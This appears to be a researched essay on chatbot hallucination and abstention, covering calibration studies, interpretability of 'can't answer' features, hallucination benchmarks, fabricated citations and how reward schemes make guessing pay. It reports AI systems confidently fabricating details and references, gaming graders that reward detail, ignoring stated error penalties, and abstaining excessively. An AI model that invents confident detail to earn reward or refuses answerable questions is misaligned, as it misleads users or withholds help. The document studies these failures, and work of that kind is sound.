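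When asked 200 unanswerable questions, a chatbot trained on the edited data gave replies that annotators judged appropriate 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the original data. The two chatbots also used different training methods, so the editing may not explain the whole difference. The chatbot trained on the edited data also scored higher for engagingness, with 2.60 against 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 4, but annotators rated engagingness only for replies that the source supported. The result therefore shows that honest replies needn't be dull, but not that people would prefer them to entertaining replies with invented detail.

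### The case against frequent abstention

The early researchers had a stronger argument than the table of four cases suggests. Their chatbots didn't reserve "I don't know" for questions they couldn't answer. The film chatbot said it so often that the phrase was poor evidence of what it could have answered. GenericBot takes this to the extreme by answering every question with "I don't know". Many of its replies happen to be true, but they give the user no way to tell an easy question from a hard one.

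Blanket hedges have the same weakness, as Bayes' theorem shows:

P(right | hedge) = P(right) × P(hedge | right) / P(hedge)

If a chatbot hedges every answer, P(hedge | right) and P(hedge) are both 1, and the hedge leaves the chance that the answer is right unchanged. Suppose the chatbot gets 60 out of 100 questions right. This table compares hedging everything with hedging 12 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones:

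| Policy | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge everything | 60 of 100 (60%) | None given |
| Hedge selectively | 12 of 44 (27%) | 48 of 56 (86%) |

Selective hedging lets users know which answers to check, though it doesn't make the chatbot more accurate. New users may still learn from a blanket hedge that the chatbot makes mistakes, but a single notice would work just as well.

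Even a justified abstention can leave users dissatisfied. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an AI system for policy and development research that abstains when it lacks evidence. One called "I don't know" "half of the answer". Another said that if AVA kept replying that way, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third wanted it to suggest where else to look, as a helpful person would, which would make the admission informative. The interviews show that users disagree, but not how common each view is.

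*AgentAbstain* calls excessive abstention "equally problematic" and pairs its test cases to measure both kinds of error. Which error is worse surely depends on the use. An unnecessary "I don't know" about a film wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while an invented dose of a medicine could do serious harm. But if a chatbot declines most medical questions, its users have to look for the information elsewhere, possibly in a worse source.

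### Matching the wording to the accuracy

Linguistic calibration is the match between how confident a reply sounds and how likely it is to be right. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues measured it in BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Facebook, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They asked it thousands of trivia questions without letting it look anything up. Crowdworkers judged whether each answer was right and whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident.

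BlenderBot got about 5% of the questions right, yet it answered more than a quarter of all the questions confidently. About 14% of those confident answers were right.

The version Mielke and colleagues tested also had to produce at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know". They kept this setting because people had rated that version the most engaging. As a result, many replies admitted ignorance and then carried on. When asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot replied that it wasn't sure, but wrongly claimed to know that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. The minimum length forced the chatbot to add something after an honest admission, even though it didn't reward detail directly.

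Mielke and colleagues changed the wording in three steps:

1. They trained a second network, the calibrator, to estimate the chance that a BlenderBot answer was right. It learned from 50,000 questions and had no access to the correct answer when making an estimate.
2. They fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite its own answers with a requested level of confidence, while keeping the content the same as far as possible.
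3. They requested confident wording when the estimate was above 0.375 and doubtful wording otherwise.

The table shows the results on 3,793 new questions. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Original BlenderBot | With controlled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of these that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Confident and right | about 145 | about 28 |
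| Confident and wrong | about 917 | about 44 |

BlenderBot's confidence became a much better guide to its accuracy. Confident errors fell by about 95%, but confident correct answers also fell, by about 80%. BlenderBot still gave about as many right answers overall, but it hedged most of them. It sounded confident on only 2% of questions, which is close to hedging every answer. That seems about right for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, though it would be a poor result for a better-informed one.

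Controlling the wording also didn't stop the chatbot from guessing. When asked what type of animal a garron is (it is a small horse), the original chatbot said it was a lizard native to the Americas. The new version said it wasn't sure but thought it was a lizard, then added without hedging that Garron is also a town in France. When the researchers asked for a confident answer to the *Sound of Music* question, the chatbot said there were eight children, when there are seven, and included Sally Field and Johnny Depp among them. This is one example, but it shows that asking for confidence can also produce invented detail.

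The calibrator worked nearly as well when given only the question. It may therefore have learned which kinds of question BlenderBot tends to get wrong, such as those beginning with "Who" or "Which", as much as how accurately BlenderBot answers on a particular subject. Predictions based on the kind of question are still useful to a user.

Later methods are similar but start from better models. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates confidence by sampling repeated answers to a question, adds a matching hedge, and fine-tunes the model on the result to change its hedges without changing its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording after the model has answered, but its hedges can only be as good as the confidence estimate they are based on. Without such methods, most of the models in *Can Large Language Models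 Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) produced poorly calibrated hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models hedge little because they tend to favour being helpful and decisive.

### A default of declining to answer

A model could invent details because it has no internal signal that information is missing, or because it has one that affects the reply too little. Researchers have looked for evidence by examining the networks' internals.

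In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. To trace how features affect one another, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network. They then tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model.

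Researchers asked a language model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the model was completing the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it supplied "pickleball". When it was answering as an assistant, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The researchers attribute the difference to fine-tuning.

When the model acts as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known people and known answers suppress it. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the known features. When the researchers artificially strengthened those features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a sport apparently at random, such as chess. The model sometimes expressed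 uncertainty about Jordan when they weakened the same features.

The mechanism depends on whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as whether the model knows the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features that mark a name as known. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this kind of error as a misfire, in which a familiar name switches off the model's default of declining to answer and the model then produces a plausible answer.

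This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists in one model, but it doesn't fully explain fabrication. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases. They had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

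In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found a similar effect in Google's Gemma-4-12B, using questions in Polish about people and places. The model declined 24% of questions about well-known subjects and 73% about unknown ones. Adjusting a familiarity signal in one layer could raise the refusal rate for well-known subjects to 100% or cut the rate for unknown ones to 0%.

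Some of the apparently needless refusals may have been honest. Gemma declined to answer questions about seven of the 42 athletes whom Brzezinka had classed as well known, and most of those seven names produced a weak familiarity signal. A model can have learned very little about an athlete who is famous in Poland.

Brzezinka also found that internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families studied, but only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without special prompting. A model can therefore have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) provides further evidence from a classical Chinese model that had no fine-tuning. Its internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger during training, but the model never learned to put uncertainty into words.

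Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision itself in ten open models. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the likeliest start of an answer with its score for the likeliest start of an abstention:

margin = highest score for starting an answer − highest score for starting an abstention

A positive margin favours answering, and its sign matched what the model then did about 98% of the time. On average, the margin favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

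This seems to contradict the finding that Claude declines by default, but the studies used different models and different questions, many of which involved missing evidence instead of unfamiliar names. In each study, the network contains information about whether to answer, but that information doesn't always control the reply.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to read the relevant parts of each model and decide whether it should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than decisions based on the margin. Wrong abstentions on answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%. So developers can avoid some of the abstentions that make a chatbot less useful without accepting more fabrication.

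## Confident fabrication in current chatbots and how readers judge detail

A chatbot can have an internal signal that it doesn't know something and still answer. The result is often a confident fabrication, meaning specific content that the chatbot has no adequate basis for and presents without any sign of doubt. In the lighthouse example, "On 4 May 1862" is a confident fabrication if the leaflet gives only the year.

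| What the leaflet gives | Reply | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| The year only | "On 4 May 1862." | A confident fabrication |
| The wrong year, because of a misprint | "In 1826." | An ordinary error |
| The year only | "In 1862. I'm only guessing, but perhaps in May." | A flagged guess |
| The correct year | "In 1871", to keep the visitor away | A lie |

The ordinary error has a basis, although a bad one. The flagged guess has no basis for the month, but the flag shows the visitor which part to distrust. Only a lie requires the speaker to believe something other than what they say and to intend to mislead.

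The first reply would still be a fabrication even if the lighthouse happened to open on 4 May. Putting a standard disclaimer on every answer wouldn't turn the reply into a guess that is labelled as one.

"Adequate basis" is the hardest part to apply. A date that barely appears in the training data may be an adequate basis for a pub quiz answer but not for a legal document. Readers also can't see what basis a chatbot has. Asking again sometimes exposes a poor one, as when a chatbot gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person. But a chatbot may invent the same answer every time, so a stable answer is only weak evidence of a good basis.

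### Guesses, lies and confabulations

Some commentators object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model perceives something that isn't there. They think "guess" is more accurate. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question will often write something plausible, because a blank earns nothing, and nobody would call that hallucinating. On this view, a chatbot that invents a date is also guessing, though it does so more often and more confidently than most people could without embarrassment.

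Others prefer "confabulation", a term from psychology and neurology for false memories that people produce without knowing they are false. The two sides disagree about whether the model is at all aware that it is guessing. Those who think it is point to differences in a model's internal activity when it invents something. But a person's brain activity can also differ between true and false memories when they accept both as real, so such differences don't show that the model is aware. More sceptical critics object that a language model only continues text, so it doesn't know or guess anything.

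The studies of models' internals suggest that different kinds of fabrication may need different names. Some models have a signal that a name is unfamiliar but answer anyway, which resembles guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's paper is closer to confabulation, because the signal that should have stopped the answer was wrong.

The word "lie" is harder to justify in either case, because the chatbot may not have represented the truth at all. A fabrication can arise without any purpose. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in Harvard's journal on misinformation, traces a hallucination to technical weaknesses in several layers, such as gaps in the training data and conflicting sources in a search. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with a false output resulting when the holes line up.

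These distinctions matter less to readers than whether the reply gives any warning. They matter more to developers, because a model that doesn't use a good signal needs a different fix from one whose signal is wrong.

### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

No test measures confident fabrication directly. The nearest large one is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions test both what a model can recall and whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge. They cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

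A model can answer correctly, incorrectly or partially, or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three main numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right. The net score rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, so it works like this:

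net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The third number is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. The rate is therefore the share of its failures that took the form of a wrong answer, and it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. These four invented models, each with 100 questions and no partial answers, show the difference:

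| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Cautious | 30 | 3 | 67 | 27 | 4% |
| Only outputs "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The second model is wrong on 30% of questions, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines to answer. A model's hallucination rate can also rise as the model improves. If the balanced model learned enough that it answered 90 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declined the other 5, it would make half as many errors as before, but its hallucination rate would double to 50%.

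The rate only approximates confident fabrication. It includes errors that a model picked up from its training text and leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct.

### The newest rates

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that this unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis confirms the figure to the nearest whole number, listing Gemini 4 Carbon at 4%, followed by another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, also at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than Meena had in 2020. A model that small can't store many facts, so its place on the list probably reflects how often it declines to answer.

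Voss says Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is an easy misreading of the definition. If Carbon got exactly 45% of the questions right, it failed on 55%, and 4.2% of those is about 2.3% of all questions. It declined or only partly answered most of the other questions it failed.

A different model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, has the best net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. The gap between these numbers means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it failed on only 21%, its hallucination rate, the share of those failures where it gave a wrong answer, must be around 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

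Here are the two models side by side, with Carbon's accuracy set at the minimum of 45%:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 45% |
| Wrong | about 12% | about 2% |
| Declined or partial | about 9% | about 53% |
| Share of full answers that are right | about 87% | about 95% |

Whether Carbon or Fable is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. On the table's figures, Carbon would overtake Fable if a wrong answer did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good. If Carbon's accuracy is above 45%, that threshold would be lower.

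Models have improved quickly over the past year. When the test appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because of their accuracy. By about April 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

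The newer figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised test, so the rise in accuracy from 57% to 79% if anything understates the improvement. The effect on hallucination rates is less clear, since a model might guess more or decline more on harder questions, but the change seems unlikely to account for a fall from 17% to 4%.

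Developers could also have trained on the public part of the test. To check, the firm compared net scores on the public questions with scores on questions it keeps private. Across 86 models, the correlation between the two was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. The gains therefore don't seem to come from memorised questions.

These rates apply only to difficult questions that a model must answer by recall. Voss also cites a summarising test, in which the model is given the source text, with rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4. Ranking these two models against Carbon, which has a similar rate of 4.2%, would be a mistake because the summarising rates have a different denominator and come from a much easier task.

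### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a clear example of confident fabrication. It gives a specific author, year and title, and people seldom express doubt in a bibliography. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% were fake.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely invented a reference, although some other models still did. The experiment was one of 50 that the two Stanford researchers repeated on 20 models, released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. For each finding they fitted a trend line to see how much of the original effect remained in September 2026:

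| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Fabricated citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Invented software packages, hallucination in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly findings about preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | Language models that judge replies favouring their own |

"Expired" means that a fifth or less of the effect remains. If the effect was measured as the share of fake references, a finding of 55% would count as expired once the rate fell to 11% or less. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in a few models. The best models seem to be well below the threshold, though. In a commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) reads its results as showing a rate "at or approaching zero" in frontier models, and adds that any rate above zero is too high.

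This is convincing evidence of a large improvement, because Queen and Zou used the original prompts and changed only the models. It is more limited evidence about fabrication as a whole, because short literature reviews mostly call for well-known papers. The same study found that hallucination in niche subjects had decreased but not disappeared. Slightly older models without search still gave many bad references when Fan and colleagues asked them harder research questions.

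A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim beside it. Fan and colleagues found this fault more often than invented references, and search reduced it less. If this is the main fault that remains, readers will have to open the source to find it, whereas they can catch an invented title by looking it up.

Many readers didn't do even that when invented titles were common. By 2025, fake references had spread through a good deal of published research, and checks by journals and preprint servers caught only some of them. Voss reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI as of June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The count could rise even as fabrication rates fell, because it also depends on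 how many lawyers use chatbots, which models they use, and how carefully opponents and judges check. The cases do show that a fabricated citation can look right to a professional who has every reason to verify it.

### Confidence in out-of-date answers

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied more ordinary questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

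The annotators used five criteria. Factuality covers accuracy and hallucination, and transparency covers sources and whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. The others are timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Separating factuality from transparency is useful because a single quality score could hide the difference between a wrong answer with a warning and a wrong answer without one.

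The results were mixed, but many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots did worse in an earlier trial, described in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, where they made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. However, the two exercises used different tasks.

Most of the recurring faults were ordinary errors rather than fabrications. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. An old figure has a basis, so it isn't a fabrication by the definition above, but the replies expressed no doubt, and the reader was no better off than with an invented figure. Giving the date of the information would have largely solved the problem.

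Several chatbots also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These replies needed more detail. A reply that said the answer depends on where the user lives, then gave all four rules, would be longer and more specific than the wrong answer, and more honest about where each rule applies. Developers who discourage detail to reduce fabrication could make this kind of error more common.

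By asking every day, Full Fact found some inconsistency, including one chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether, but it found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. Someone who asks once would see only that day's answer. The study used 22 questions, mostly about Britain and chosen for their public importance, so it is good for finding types of failure but can't provide a general error rate.

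### Why detail persuades

In conversations between people, detail is often a good sign of knowledge, partly because a speaker who gives an exact date risks having a listener check it. If detail were a bad sign, people would presumably have learned to ignore it. Under Grice's maxim of Quality, listeners also expect speakers to have evidence for what they say, so they can reasonably take a precise statement as a sign of precise evidence.

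The same inference can fail badly with a chatbot. Suppose that people and chatbots each face 100 questions about exact dates, and in each group the answer is available for 40 of them. Everyone gives the date in 36 of those 40 cases. They differ only in how often they invent a date for the other 60. (All of these numbers are made up.)

| Who answers | Dates with a basis | Invented dates | Share of dates with a basis |
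|---|---|---|---|
| People, who invent 5% of the time | 36 | 3 | 92% |
| A chatbot that invents 80% of the time | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| A chatbot that invents 4% of the time | 36 | about 2 | 94% |

A reader who is used to people will trust an exact date about 92% of the time. With the first chatbot, that trust will be misplaced in more than half of cases. The second chatbot has no more knowledge than the first, but it deserves the trust because it declines when it has no answer, which makes its dates informative again. The two may write in the same style, so a reader can't tell from a single date which chatbot produced it.

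In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Bell and Loftus had people act as jurors and read about a robbery and murder trial, varying how much trivial detail the eyewitnesses gave. The amount of detail influenced the participants' judgments of guilt even when the detail had nothing to do with the culprit. Participants apparently took a memory for small things as a sign of a good memory in general.

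Because the researchers controlled the testimony, the experiment can show that the detail caused the difference in judgments. The participants weren't necessarily foolish to be influenced by it, since a witness who remembers minor details may really have been paying attention. The experiment used written summaries of a trial with human witnesses, and people may hold a chatbot to a different standard. A chatbot also doesn't observe a crime, so the detail it gives can't reflect how closely it was paying attention.

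In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

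That result is closer to everyday chatbot use than a mock trial is, but length isn't the same as detail. A long explanation may contain more facts, more reasoning steps or just more words, and any of these could raise confidence. The participants were also rating answers in a study, whereas someone about to act on an answer might be more careful, or less careful if they were in a hurry. To isolate the effect of invented detail, researchers would need to keep the answer, length and tone the same and vary only the number of specific facts.

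Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. People's estimates then moved closer to the model's confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' overconfidence therefore seems to come partly from the chatbot's wording, which developers can change.

Language models that judge answers have a similar weakness. Queen and Zou classed the finding that they prefer longer answers as weakened, so newer judges still have this preference to some degree. When developers use such a judge to score replies in training, extra length can earn a reward before any person reads the answer.

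## Why a reward for detail can make guessing pay

If people and automated judges give higher scores to detailed answers, a chatbot trained on those scores may score higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance. This argument assumes that raters reward detail whenever they see it, that they penalise a false detail only when they notice it's false, and that training makes the highest-scoring replies more common. All three assumptions are plausible, but none of them always holds.

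### The expected reward of a guess

Suppose the visitor asks when the lighthouse opened, and this time the chatbot has no leaflet. From its training text, it has learned just enough that "In 1862" has a 20% chance of being right and "In the 1860s" has a 70% chance. A rater gives 1 point for an exact year, half a point for a decade and nothing for "I don't know", then takes off 2 points for any error they notice. On average, a reply earns:

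expected reward = s − v × k × (1 − p)

Here s is the reward for detail, p is the chance that the reply is right, v is the chance that the rater notices an error, and k is the penalty for a noticed error. The expected reward is 1 − 1.6v for a reply that gives the year and 0.5 − 0.6v for one that gives the decade.

| Chance of noticing an error (v) | "In 1862" | "In the 1860s" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
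| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0 |

Giving the year has the highest expected reward when v is below 0.5, giving the decade does between 0.5 and about 0.83, and saying "I don't know" does above that. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is general. Extra detail raises the expected reward when the bonus for it is larger than v × k times the drop in the chance of being right, so this happens more often when raters notice fewer errors.

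Setting the expected reward above zero gives the break-even point, the confidence at which a guess starts to beat "I don't know":

p > 1 − s / (v × k)

If v × k is no larger than s, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so even a guess that is almost certainly wrong raises the expected reward. A small enough penalty can cause this even when raters notice every error.

The riskier claim also has a lower break-even point. When raters notice every error, giving the exact year raises the expected reward if the year's chance of being right is above 50%, but giving the decade does so only above 75%, because the larger reward for the year offsets more of the expected penalty. Most readers would surely want the exact year to have the higher break-even point.

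Real rewards are less tidy. LaMDA's ranking formula, for instance, has no separate penalty for errors.

### Grading by accuracy alone

Kalai and colleagues analysed a different incentive to guess. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some reply must have a chance of earning the point.

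They also checked ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing invented material. More recently, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining.

Accuracy-only grading gives points for a guess only when it is right, so "In 1862" earns an average of 0.2. A reward for detail can give points for a wrong guess too. If raters notice no errors, "In 1862" earns the full point, as would any other year. The chatbot then gains nothing by learning the real date, because any increase in p is multiplied by v × k, which is zero in this case. Under accuracy-only grading, learning the date would raise the reward from 0.2 to 1.

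Kalai and colleagues' results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, show how large the difference can be. The last three rows are calculated from the first three, assuming all answers are equally detailed.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, accuracy only | 24 | 22 |
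| Points if every specific answer earns 1 | 99 | 48 |
| Points if errors also lose 1 | −51 | −4 |

Accuracy-only grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. If every specific answer earned a point and nobody noticed errors, o4-mini would lead by 51 points. For the other model to overtake it, v × k would have to exceed about 1.04. So a reward for detail with weak checking can encourage guessing much more than accuracy-only grading does.

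### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Their suggested wording tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Their paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't match the formula.) Answering then pays exactly when p is above t:

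p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0 when p > t

Some national exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty matters because the right level of caution depends on its size. A hidden penalty would favor cautious models if it were large and bolder ones if it were small, but a model that adjusts to a stated penalty could do well in both cases. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, since they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence.

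The version of their paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 calls this an open rubric. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the rubric as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. This is the same rule on a different scale, so the break-even point is still t. Four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored lower than a model that always abstained.

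Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models hardly respond to stated penalties. They told models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models almost never abstained. The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had applied the break-even rule to their stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. Even with the rule, all ten models listed would have scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, because they were often confident about wrong answers. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

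Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. In another test, Moon stated the chance that the model's answer was right, so the model only had to compare two numbers. The threshold still made very little difference.

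Applying the threshold outside the model gave more control. Moon used questions with known answers to correct each model's confidence in its own answers, then let an answer through only if the corrected confidence was above the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, and 4% at 90%. This method scored better than the "I abstain" line at 50%, but the difference at 75% was unclear. When Moon corrected the confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to a set about less popular subjects, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75%.

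These results are a good reason not to rely on the instruction alone. They are a weaker objection to grading with open rubrics, because a model that ignores the threshold gets a low score, and developers who care about the score would have to train it to follow the threshold. More basically, the rubric only works for questions with checkable answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. If a question asks for a year, "in the 1860s" might be true, but a strict grader could count it as wrong or as an abstention.

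### When raters don't pay for detail

Raters don't always prefer the more detailed reply. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, one specific answer mentioned that exercise lowers inflammation and diabetes risk, while the vague version said that it "supports health". They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models on 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research.

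The reward models chose the vague answers more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Three general-purpose language models used as judges also chose vague answers more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may have been penalised less often in the training data because they are harder to prove false. In the formula, v is low for a vague claim, so a chatbot can earn points by listing many safe generalities. All four reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so others may behave differently.

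The argument therefore applies only if the reward gives more detailed replies higher scores. Developers can test for this by scoring pairs of replies that differ in detail but not in accuracy.

Rewards may also favour guessing by penalising honest alternatives. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in chatbot replies and another group rate the same replies for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault did, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. If "I don't know" loses a points instead of earning 0, the break-even point falls:

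p > 1 − (s + a) / (v × k)

In the lighthouse example, taking half a point off for "I don't know" would lower the break-even point for the exact year from 50% to 25%, even if raters noticed every error. The decade would then be the best reply at v = 1, because it would lose 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" would lose 0.5.

Adding a warning to a guess can also lower its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. A sensible reward would rank a wrong answer with this warning above the same answer without it, but all five models preferred the direct wrong answer. They also became less accurate at identifying the right answer when it carried the warning, by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a reward could remove the warning from a guess without making the guess any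 better. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in all five models by removing the part of their internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones.

### Raters who check facts

If raters look up every claim, v approaches 1 and a large enough penalty makes unsupported guesses lose reward on average. Google had raters do this for LaMDA, so the second premise isn't true of all human feedback. Detail may even make errors easier to catch, because a rater can look up an exact year in seconds, while a broad claim may be hard to confirm or reject. If raters notice 90% of wrong years but only half of wrong decades, the year in the lighthouse example earns −0.44 and the decade earns 0.20.

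Raters who don't look things up may notice fewer errors in confident replies. Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed chatbots to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative replies. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. So a confident tone can raise the expected reward of a false detail by lowering v. The study used models from 2023, and the researchers' own count had some bias, but any rater who judges by impression faces this problem.

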